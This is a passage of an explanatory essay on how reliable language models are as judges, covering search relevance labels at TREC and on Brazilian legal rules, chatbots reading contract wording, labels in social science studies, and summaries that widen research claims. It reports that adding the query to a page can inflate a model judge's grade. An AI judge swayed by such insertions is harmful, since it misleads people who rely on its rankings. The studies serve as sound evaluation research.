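Suppose a housing charity tries out two search systems, A and B, on a question about tenancy law. Each returns ten pages, with none in common. A person finds 6 of A's pages relevant and 4 of B's. A machine finds 8 and 6. Both put A ahead by two pages, so the charity would buy A whichever reader it trusted. But the totals don't show whether the person and the machine had the same pages in mind. At worst, the labels could fall like this:

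| System | Both say relevant | Only the person does | Only the machine does | Neither does | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

For A, the two readers give 14 "relevant" labels over ten pages, so they must both label at least four pages relevant. For B, they give exactly ten, so they need not label any of the same pages relevant. With the least possible overlap, the readers match on 4 labels out of 20, and kappa is −0.6, much worse than chance. With the same totals, they can also match on 16, which gives a kappa of 0.6. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1 in both cases.

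A real judge is unlikely to be as extreme as the one in the table, but if a developer reports only a tau, readers can't tell where the judge lies between those extremes.

### Forty-six search systems at TREC 2025

TREC's 2025 track on retrieval augmented generation (systems that search for passages and write an answer from them) measured agreement both on averages and on single texts. Its queries were "narratives" of two or three sentences. In one, someone wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. The organisers split each narrative into sub-topics and labelled a passage 4 if it covered four or more of them, 3 if it covered two or three, 2 if it covered one, 1 if it was related but covered none, and 0 if it was unrelated.

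NIST assessors labelled passages for 22 narratives, and the organisers collected a second set of labels from an ensemble of language models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from Qwen and OpenAI. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 46 search runs under both sets of labels. On a measure of the top 30 results, the two rankings of the runs have a Kendall's tau of about 0.92, with only 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs in opposite orders.

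The same twenty runs ranked highest under both sets of labels. Tau among those twenty was about 0.81, much higher than the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found for the top twenty in 2024. Among the top ten, tau was 0.51. Those ten runs had human scores between 0.63 and 0.69, so a second group of assessors might well have ranked them differently too.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe much more scatter between human and machine scores on single narratives. Similarly, in the 2024 track, tau fell sharply when runs were ranked on one query at a time.

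In a separate task that tested the labels themselves, participants and organisers submitted 36 sets of automatic labels. The best sets matched the NIST label on only 30% to 34% of passages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B came first, matching 34%, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.21. GPT-5 matched 29%, with a kappa of 0.10. Two other sets matched 32% but had kappas of 0.01 and 0.00, so a match rate of about a third can come from chance alone.

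The 0.92 and the 34% come from different judges, so together they only suggest that poor labels can produce excellent rankings. The organisers entered an ensemble in the labelling task, and it matched 27% of the human labels, with a kappa of 0.18. If the same ensemble ranked the runs, then a single judge produced both poor labels and an excellent ranking, but the organisers don't say whether it was the same one.

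The match rates also count near misses as errors. A judge who counts one sub-topic too many is often wrong by only one step on the five-point scale. No second assessor labelled these passages, but the people who relabelled TREC 2019 passages agreed poorly with the original assessors, so another person might have done no better than GPT-OSS. The low match rates are a reason to distrust any single grade for a passage, whether from a person or a machine, but they don't show that machines grade worse than people.

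### Why the rankings survive

Averaging removes a lot of error. With 22 narratives and 30 results for each, a run's score rests on 660 labels. Suppose a judge is wrong by a full grade every time, but up or down at random. The run's average grade would then typically be off by 1/√660, or about 0.04 of a grade. (The real measure gives more weight to the results near the top, so this is only a rough guide.)

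Averaging doesn't reduce a bias towards particular systems, as an example from the 2025 track shows. GPT-OSS 120B and the NIST assessors both judged whether the passages cited in an answer supported its sentences. The model gave almost every system a higher score than the assessors did, but by very different amounts. One system scored 0.57 from the assessors and 0.63 from the model, while another scored 0.41 and 0.68. A buyer choosing between those two on the model's scores would have picked the one the assessors rated lower. Agreement over all the systems was still high, and the organisers consider the model a reliable substitute for people when comparing whole systems.

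### Generous labels, confidently given

Yu and colleagues measured overrating in four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The models labelled passages from TREC 2019 and 2020 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave a higher label than the human assessor in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. Most errors were mild. The models seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top label but often called it marginally or moderately relevant. When the only choices were "relevant" and "not relevant", the share of overrated passages fell to between 19% and 45%.

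If a model's confidence were lower for its wrong labels, a developer could send the low-confidence ones to a person to check. To test for this, the team recorded the probability each model gave to the label it chose. On the 2019 data, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it wrongly did so. Gemma's confidence was very slightly higher when it was wrong. The largest gap for any model was about four percentage points, too small to help much in finding errors.

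The models did better at comparing two passages than at grading one, but only when their preference didn't depend on the order of the passages. The models compared each pair in both orders, and a model changed its preference in 24% to 45% of pairs. This happened in nearly a third of the pairs that set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one. When a model's preference stayed the same, it agreed with the human labels 85% to 93% of the time. These models mostly miss differences in quality and seldom reverse them. That may be part of the reason why rankings hold up, since such a judge will still tend to favour the better system over enough queries.

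### Shared words and shared meaning

To find out what the models were responding to, the team took passages that both the human assessor and the model had labelled irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- a sentence that answers the query in other words: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions"
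- a sentence that mentions "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together
- the query itself, repeated.

Most models gave a 1 or a 2 to passages with the real answer and hardly ever a 3. The sentence that only listed the words also raised some models' labels. Gemma rated it about as highly as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave it a 0. Repeating the query had the strongest effect. Gemma gave the top label to most of the passages that began with the query, though adding it made them no more useful. The labels from Mistral and Qwen changed fairly little.

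The first finding is less damning than the other two. A person might also give a 2 to a passage that answers the question once and then changes topic, since it isn't a perfect result. The team didn't ask people to label the altered passages, so the study can't show whether they would. But no competent reader would give a page full marks for repeating the question, and anyone who wants a page to rank well can easily add the question to it.

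Length also affected the models' labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened passages without changing their meaning, the labels tended to fall. Longer versions raised the labels of weak passages but sometimes lowered those of strong ones. Switching sentences between active and passive voice made almost no difference.

### Larger models lean both ways

The largest of those models has 8 billion parameters, and not all judges are generous. GPT-4o gave too many top labels at TREC 2024, but GPT-4 with Bing's best prompt was stricter than the assessors. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found even stricter judges among OpenAI's cheaper models.

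They used Wikipedia articles from INEX, an evaluation campaign whose assessors had highlighted all the text that answered a query and nothing else. An article counted as relevant if it contained any highlighting. The models first classified each article as relevant or irrelevant. The table gives the range over the 2009 and 2010 collections. Its last column covers only irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in their top 100, which are the most likely to be misjudged as relevant.

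| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90–94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61–72% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57–64% | 17–19% |

The two OpenAI models rejected between 28% and 43% of the articles that people had marked as relevant. The question given to the models may explain some of these rejections. INEX's rule counts a long article as relevant even if only one sentence is useful, but a model prompted to judge the article as a whole could reasonably label it irrelevant.

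Saha and colleagues also checked whether Llama's false alarms came from shared words, as the insertion tests suggest. Among the high-ranked irrelevant articles, Llama's relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with scores from the keyword formula BM25. Shared words therefore seem to explain just a small part of the errors in ordinary articles. But search systems had already picked these articles, so most probably shared words with the query, which would make a correlation harder to detect.

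### The right label for a different passage

Two readers can agree that a page is relevant but disagree about why. For example, a long web page on tenancies might have a general section on fees and, much further down, the rule about giving notice before 1 March. If a person marks the rule as the relevant part and a model marks the general section, their yes-or-no labels for the page will still match.

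INEX's highlights made it possible to measure this. In the second part of the experiment, the models saw six worked examples and then had to extract the relevant text from articles that people had judged relevant. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's text that the person had also highlighted. Recall (*R*) is the share of the person's highlighting that the model found. The usual summary combines them:

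$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4.1-mini scored between 0.64 and 0.67, where 1 means identical highlighting. With one set of examples, its precision on the 2009 articles averaged 0.62 and its recall 0.72, so on average the person had not highlighted over a third of the text it chose, and it missed more than a quarter of what the person had highlighted. Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.61, partly because it highlighted too much. With one set of examples, it highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of the 2009 cases.

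GPT-4.1-mini's precision was lower when the relevant text was spread over several places (0.50) than when it formed a single block (0.62). On the articles where the first two models did worst, a third, GPT-4o-mini, had two to three times the precision of GPT-4.1-mini, though never more than about 0.25. Any third model would probably have looked better on these articles, because the researchers chose them for the first two models' failures.

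The study doesn't compare one person's highlights with another's. Two people would also start and stop in different places, so it isn't clear how far 0.67 is below the score a second person would get. The mismatch matters most when another model summarises the highlighted text, because its summary would be based on different sentences than a person would have chosen.

### Legal rules in Brazil

Most of this evidence is in English. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a Brazilian Portuguese collection from 14,469 rules and orders issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Unlike TREC 2025, it has several human labels for most texts. Four of the court's auditors independently judged documents for 46 queries on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (relevant), giving 812 query-document pairs.

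On a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, the auditors scored 0.55 to 0.73 with each other. Three language models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model) scored 0.32 to 0.53 with the auditors, below the human baseline, partly because they overrated relevance. For 360 pairs, every auditor who gave a label chose "irrelevant", so human label variation can't explain the models' errors there. GPT-5-mini agreed with the auditors on only about half of those pairs, and DeepSeek on about three-quarters.

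The team then ranked 15 search systems using each model's labels and using the auditors' average. They gave each model two prompts, one for a label alone and one for a short reason followed by a label. The tau values below are based on a measure of the top ten results in which relevant documents near the top count most.

| Judge | Average distance from the auditors' mean label | Tau with the auditors' ranking |
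|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, label only | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reason first | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini, label only | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini, reason first | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Sabiazinho-4, label only | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The judge that agreed most with the auditors on single documents produced the worst ranking of systems, and the judge that agreed least tied for the best. This is stronger evidence than the TREC contrast because both columns describe the same judges on the same documents.

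Tau also varied with the measure used to score the systems. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 for the rank of the first relevant document, but was lower, at 0.77 to 0.87, for two measures that count relevant documents in the top ten and ignore their order. Fernandes and colleagues therefore advise against using machine labels for those counts. The gap between the measures may be partly due to chance, because there were 46 queries and eight of the 15 systems were variants of one keyword formula.

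Taken alone, two of the four auditors gave rankings with a tau of only 0.54, far below that of any model. But they had left 99 and 87 pairs unlabelled, and gaps like that can distort a ranking, so these scores don't show that the machines ranked systems better than an expert.

A newer kind of model gave similar results. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) tested Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. Jev returns only structured decisions, such as a choice from a fixed list of labels, not text. On the same legal collection, it matched the auditors' combined label for 54.8% of pairs, and its labels ranked the systems with a tau of 0.90 or 0.92, depending on the measure.

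That 54.8% is lower than the 63% a program would get by calling everything irrelevant, since the auditors' combined label was "irrelevant" for 513 of the 812 pairs. Such a program would also give every search system a score of zero, so it couldn't rank them. A judge can therefore match more labels than another judge and still be useless for comparing systems.

The direction of Jev's errors varied by collection. Its label was too high for 35% of the pairs in the court's collection and too low for 10%. On legislative proposals from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, where one expert had labelled each pair, it was too high for 15% and too low for 20%. Tau for the proposals was 0.92 to 0.93. Whether a judge overrates pairs evidently depends on the collection and its labellers as well as on the model.

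### Which uses turn on single labels

Whether machine labels suit a use depends mainly on what happens when one label is wrong. If a company compares two versions of its search engine over hundreds of queries, one wrong label among thousands has little effect on the result. Machine labels are good enough for that, and for rejecting poor prototypes, as long as the machine judge does not favour one of the systems and the systems are not nearly equal. Choosing among the ten best runs at TREC 2025 would still have needed people.

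It is less safe to use machine labels to find the queries a search engine handles badly. Each query's score is based on a few dozen labels at most, so errors are much less likely to cancel out. A developer could reasonably let a machine suggest the problem queries and have a person check them before changing anything.

In other uses, errors on single texts do not average out. For a lawyer who has to hand over every document relevant to a case, each wrong rejection matters, and a model as strict as GPT-4.1-mini was on the INEX articles would drop between 28% and 39% of what people had marked. Llama 3.1 8B would drop only 6% to 10%, but it would also pass on 70% of the irrelevant articles most easily mistaken for relevant ones, so it would save the lawyer little reading. Neither tau nor kappa would help much in choosing between the two models. The lawyer needs separate rates for wrong rejections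 and wrong acceptances, measured on documents like the ones in the case.

Answering one person's question also belongs in this group. If a ranker gives the maximum score to a notice from the wrong building, the tenant who gave notice on 10 March may get the wrong answer, even if the system scores well over thousands of other queries.

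## Do classifications depend on how the question is worded?

A court interpreting a contract also depends on how a single text is read. Some American judges and legal scholars propose asking a language model what the disputed words mean. This turns interpretation into a classification task, often with only two labels, such as "covered" and "not covered" for a loss under an insurance policy.

The label may depend on how someone phrases the question. At Bing, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted agreement with human assessors by as much as 0.22 on the kappa scale. Bing could test each version against human labels and keep the best one, but a judge with a new dispute has no such labels.

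### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

US courts often give the words of a statute or contract their *ordinary meaning*, which is what an ordinary speaker of American English would take them to mean. Judges usually determine it from dictionaries, invented examples and their own sense of the language, and occasionally from surveys or large collections of text. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to ask 100 ordinary speakers.

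Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted language models about the meaning of disputed terms in two opinions in 2024. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and whose insurance applied to "landscaping". Newsom asked the models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" In *United States v. Deleon*, the issue was whether threatening someone with a gun counts as having "physically restrained" them, and he asked the same question about that phrase. Both were concurring opinions, in which a judge adds his own views to the court's decision, so the models' answers did not decide either case.

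Newsom reasoned that language models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on a wide range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. Later, in *Deleon*, he proposed a more modest role for them, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

*Generative Interpretation* (2023), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, makes a fuller case for consulting language models. Judges who rely on their own sense of language tend to assume that most people share it, an error psychologists call false consensus bias. In one of the article's examples, an insurer refused to pay a fertiliser firm for a burglary because the burglars had left tyre marks but no visible tool marks. A survey could show whether customers expect burglary insurance to work that way, and a language model might give a similar answer for much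 less money. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the models need only be harder to misuse than the alternatives, and don't claim that they are perfect.

*Speaking of Language* (2026) objects that learning how words are used is a different ability from describing that use on request. Most people use "landscaping" correctly but would struggle to define it. Training data also contains many dictionary definitions and online arguments about words, so a model's answer may reflect those more than how people use the word. The answer could still be right, but the only way to find out is to compare it with what people say.

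### Nine ways to ask about one claim

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the US had judged the disputes for an earlier study, with about 30 people judging each one. They were asked whether the policyholder was covered and answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". In one dispute, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS.

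The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. They compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer and took the likelier one as its verdict. The nine wordings are logically equivalent, because a claim is either covered or not. (The landlord's notice would make a worse test. A strict reader could answer "no" both to "Does the notice make her pay?" and to "Does it exempt her?")

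For each model and dispute, one verdict was in the majority across the nine wordings. The table gives the share of cases in which each wording produced the other verdict.

| Question | Minority verdicts |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
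| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. About 8 would be expected to do so if every verdict were a coin toss.

The models' answers were not random, however. "Yes" or "A" means that the claim is covered in five of the wordings and that it isn't in the other four, so a model that always gave one of those answers would split five to four on every dispute. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split this way on 129 of the 138 disputes, and it always answered "covered" to the plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was much more consistent. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only 5 disputes, but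 under at least seven of them on 125 disputes (91%).

The study didn't test the nine wordings on people, so it can't show how much steadier people would be. Purushothama and colleagues accept that a question like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" would confuse plenty of human readers too. The effect of answer order is harder to excuse. Listing the same two choices in a different order changed the share of minority verdicts from 24% to 39%. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

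In court, this would give each side a reason to go "prompt shopping", trying different wordings until one produces the answer it wants. An earlier team led by Brandon Waldon, who also worked on the insurance study, had already made subtle changes to Newsom's two questions and got the opposite conclusions from a model.

### How well GPT-4 predicted the majority

A model could be perfectly steady and still disagree with people, so the researchers also tested whether the verdicts were any good. They took the difference between a model's two probabilities,

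$$\Delta = p(\text{covered}) - p(\text{not covered}),$$

and fitted the straight line that best predicted *h*, the share of people who answered "covered". With the plain yes-or-no wording, which suited GPT-4 best, the published slope and crossing point give

$$\hat h = 0.5 + 0.26\,(\Delta + 0.25)$$

This line explained 60% of the variance in the human answers. The largest instruction-tuned Llama model explained 52% with its best wording, and no other model explained more than 27%. Some of the unexplained variance is noise in the human figures. When people in general are evenly divided, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

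When GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered" (Δ = −1), the line predicts that about 30% of people still answered "covered". GPT-4's near-certainty therefore did not mean that nearly everyone agreed on the answer.

In one dispute, Belinda's home insurance covers damage when water unexpectedly escapes from an "internal source", and the policy gives a burst pipe as an example. She is a sculptor and fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages the walls. GPT-4 heavily favoured "covered", with a Δ of 0.85. At that value, the line predicts that about 79% of people would agree, but only 17% did.

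Presumably most people noticed that paint is not water. The prompt may have steered GPT-4 away from that detail, because it focused on how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is one. Belinda's lawyer would want the court to ask about "internal source", while her insurer would prefer a question about "water".

Using a cut-off to separate the two verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority in 83% of the 138 disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "covered". The 83% slightly overstates GPT-4's performance, because the researchers used its best wording and set the cut-off with the same human answers that they then tried to predict. They argue that being wrong in one case in six defeats the purpose of the tool.

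How much a model's errors matter depends on how often judges are wrong. Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) compared language models with judges, lawyers and laypeople on wording from real US cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items, or 83% where the laypeople had a clear majority. The models predicted what most people would say as well as judges who used the traditional rules of interpretation, but no better. That makes the models' error rate less alarming, but it also weakens the reason for asking a model, unless the model tends to be right where the judge is wrong.

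### Two thousand paraphrases

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of the five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used. He then measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. Purushothama and colleagues report that it changed considerably for every model he tested and every method he used to extract the answer. They add that some paraphrases altered the wording quite a lot, so the question may have changed slightly in a few.

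*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models in contract law, replies that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changes. The distinction is fair. If the probability of "covered" ranges from 55% to 95% across 2,000 paraphrases, the verdict is always the same despite the wide spread, whereas a range of only 45% to 55% includes both verdicts.

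The nine-wordings study counted verdicts and found that they often changed with the wording, though mostly in models weaker than a court would use. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to be sceptical. Trying twenty wordings would reveal a verdict that depends on the wording, but it might not reveal a mistake like the one about the paint, where GPT-4 was close to certain.

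### Models with more training

Fourteen of the 15 models in the insurance study had been trained only to predict the next word, or to do that and follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them deliberately, because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models train on. Models with little other training are the cleanest test of whether that text is enough, and evidently it isn't.

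The same choice makes the study a poor guide to the chatbots a judge would use today, which go through several later stages of training. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. The two models with only basic training showed almost none of the ability the questions tested, while versions of the same models with further training did much better.

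Even the strongest models in that test, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had trouble with ambiguity. In one question, someone says they have a lot of backstory to explain and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer had to give both readings for full marks. This weakness matters in court because contract disputes often arise from a phrase with two readings.

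*Sense and Sensitivity* by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) comes closest to repeating the insurance study on a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before answering). They collected new human answers to similar disputes and tested GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with fewer wordings. With reasoning switched on, its verdicts were relatively steady but still did not correspond well to people's answers. Better training can apparently make a model more consistent without bringing it closer to ordinary readers.

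Reasoning doesn't always improve consistency either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 logic problems, each worded in several ways. For GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the share of problems with consistent answers from 60% to 85%. For the larger GPT-5.4, the share was 87% with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised that model's consistency on problems with nested negations, which also disrupted the insurance verdicts, from 50% to 94%. But it made the model much less consistent on problems with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

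*When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that the more GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned, the less accurately they judged whether clauses in German employment contracts were lawful. This finding bears only indirectly on Newsom's proposal, because lawfulness is a question for lawyers, while ordinary meaning is about how laypeople understand a word.

### Steady answers that favour one side

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), also by Arbel, compares models with laypeople on judgements of negligence rather than word meaning. In an earlier experiment, people deciding whether someone had been negligent gave more weight to what others normally do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. The models did the same. Arbel points out that a model that had only memorised legal rules would have shown the opposite pattern, and suggests that models may have better access to lay reasoning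 than a judge with decades of legal training.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found similar overall agreement but a worrying skew. They asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how long the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. They asked the models and half of the people what amount was reasonable, and the remaining people what amount was ideal. Each model answered every question twenty times.

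The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less than people's and tended to be more favourable to governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research. They had told the models to give only a number, without reasoning, which may have affected the results. If the bias is real, checking a verdict under many wordings might not reveal it, because the answers could lean the same way each time.

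### Labels that change a study's conclusion

Social scientists use language models to label thousands of texts at a time, so a single wrong verdict matters less to them than it does to Belinda. But small errors can add up to a false finding if they are more common in one group of texts.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 letters from tenants and 1,000 from landlords, and wants to know which group complains more. People would label 300 letters in each pile as complaints. A model labels the landlords' letters perfectly but also counts 60 polite requests from tenants as complaints. It agrees with people on 97% of the letters, yet it labels 36% of the tenants' letters as complaints and 30% of the landlords'. By a standard test, a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand, so the researcher would report that tenants complain more.

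Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and a range of prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on both the machine labels and the human ones. The machine labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three with the best models, and about one in two with small models. Some errors were false findings and others were missed effects, and sometimes the effect was in the wrong direction or much too large.

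A conclusion is "wrong" here if it differs from the one based on human labels, though a second group of human labellers would also have changed some of the results. Mistakes were most common for small effects close to the threshold of statistical significance, where almost any change in the labels can change the result. But Baumann and colleagues found that someone could make nearly anything look statistically significant by choosing among a few models and a handful of paraphrased prompts.

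A researcher could limit that freedom by fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results. Another option is to correct the statistics using a smaller set of human labels, though in this study such corrections mostly reduced false findings while increasing missed ones. Officials who use a chatbot to sort applications or grants, as happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities, have the same freedom, and usually no reviewer asks which other prompts they tried.

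### Offensive posts

People's labels depend on the question too, as an older study of content moderation shows. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined sets of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless, which developers used to train automatic filters. The filters were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Many of the labellers had thought phrases were rude when speakers of the dialect consider them friendly or neutral.

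When the team then changed the instructions to draw attention to a tweet's dialect, labellers were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The filters had therefore learned judgements that depended partly on how the labelling task was set up. Those 2019 filters were far simpler than today's language models, so the figures can't be applied to current chatbots.

Explaining a distinction in the prompt can also help a language model. Moderation systems often remove posts that quote a slur or a false claim in order to condemn it, because the posts contain the offending words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech, but Teaching the Distinction Helps*, found that language models made this mistake too, but less often when the prompt explained the difference between using words and mentioning them. A prompt that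 only asks "Is this post hateful?" doesn't specify whether quotation counts.

### What people read into a sentence

A question can also leave open how much a reader may infer. The tenant who gave notice on 10 March concludes that she owes the cleaning fee, although the landlord never states this. She might give one answer if asked whether the landlord's sentence "says" she must pay and another if asked whether it "means" she must.

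De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, compared how much people and models infer beyond what a text states. They used 30 sentences, half about social situations and half shorter and more factual. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2, both from 2024, listed everything each sentence stated or implied as short statements, such as "the bracelet belongs to Jill". The models then reviewed their inferences and discarded any that seemed unsupported. Finally, people labelled the statements as factual, deducible or wrong.

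On the social sentences, the models were much stricter than people. Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements shown to the human labellers, who rejected 7%. The models were also more literal, often classing a statement as an inference when people considered it a fact the sentence had stated in other words. When asked which of two events came first, the models answered that there was no clear relation about a third of the time, while a majority of people chose that answer for 7% of the pairs. People evidently fill in the order of events from what they know of everyday life.

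The gap was much smaller on the factual sentences, where Mistral rejected 15% of the statements and people rejected 11%, a difference that could easily be chance. People were stricter here than on the social sentences, perhaps because a short factual sentence gives them less to infer from. But university students judged the social sentences and paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the change may come from the labellers rather than the texts.

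The prompt may also partly explain the models' strictness. De Santis and colleagues gave them examples of inferences to keep and to reject, which indicated how strict to be. More lenient examples might have brought Mistral's rejection rate on the social sentences closer to the students' 7%.

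## Do summaries keep what a human reader would take away?

In the last experiment, models were stricter than people about what a sentence implies. When models summarise research, they more often make the opposite mistake and claim more than the text does. A summary can mislead like this without containing a false sentence. This invented abstract could go wrong in four ways:

> We sent text reminders to 400 tenants in Leeds before their deadline for giving notice. Among tenants under 30, 12% missed the deadline, compared with 20% of a similar group who got no reminder. Among older tenants, reminders made no difference. The company that supplied the reminders estimates that they could save tenants £2 million a year.

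| Change | Possible summary | What a housing officer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a qualification | In a Leeds trial, fewer tenants missed their deadline if they got a text reminder. | Reminders help tenants of all ages. |
| Widening a claim | Text reminders help tenants under 30 to meet deadlines. | They would work in any city and for any deadline. |
| Shifting emphasis | In a Leeds trial, text reminders made no difference to tenants aged 30 or over. | The trial failed. |
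| Losing who said it | Text reminders could save tenants £2 million a year. | The researchers worked this out. |

These changes often occur together. Every summary has to leave something out, but an omission matters when someone who read only the summary would act differently from someone who read the abstract. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, add that it matters whether the reader can recover the missing context. A link to the abstract would let the officer find the age limit, but the first summary gives her no reason to look for it.

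### Broader claims about research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models widen claims. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full articles, from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for three signs of a broader claim:

- a result about a specific group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
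- a result in the past tense moves into the present tense
- a finding becomes a recommendation.

A text counted as broad if it contained at least one of these. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 were broad. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts were broad.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
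| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Some of these changes could affect treatment. Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, but the abstract had claimed only that two weekly doses worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Other changes are much milder. A summary also counted as broad if it changed "was associated" to "is associated" when describing a link between weight-loss surgery and less cancer, which few readers would notice. The percentages therefore don't show how often a summary would have misled a doctor.

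Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study, and made the results worse for every model tested except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that this may resemble the way people told not to think of an elephant end up thinking of one. The prompt may instead have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a broad sentence. Minimising the randomness in how the models pick each token cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

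Newer models were often worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human feedback rewards confident answers that seem useful to everyone, though they didn't test this. They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate of 40% is twice that of the abstracts. With only 100 abstracts, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

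The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. For the same 100 full articles, summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The difference in frequency is smaller than that. If 30% of the human summaries were broad, for example, about 68% of the machine summaries would be, a little over twice as many. Journal Watch is a demanding baseline, and university press offices, which have reasons to promote findings, might widen claims more than its writers do.

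### How people and models read a broad claim

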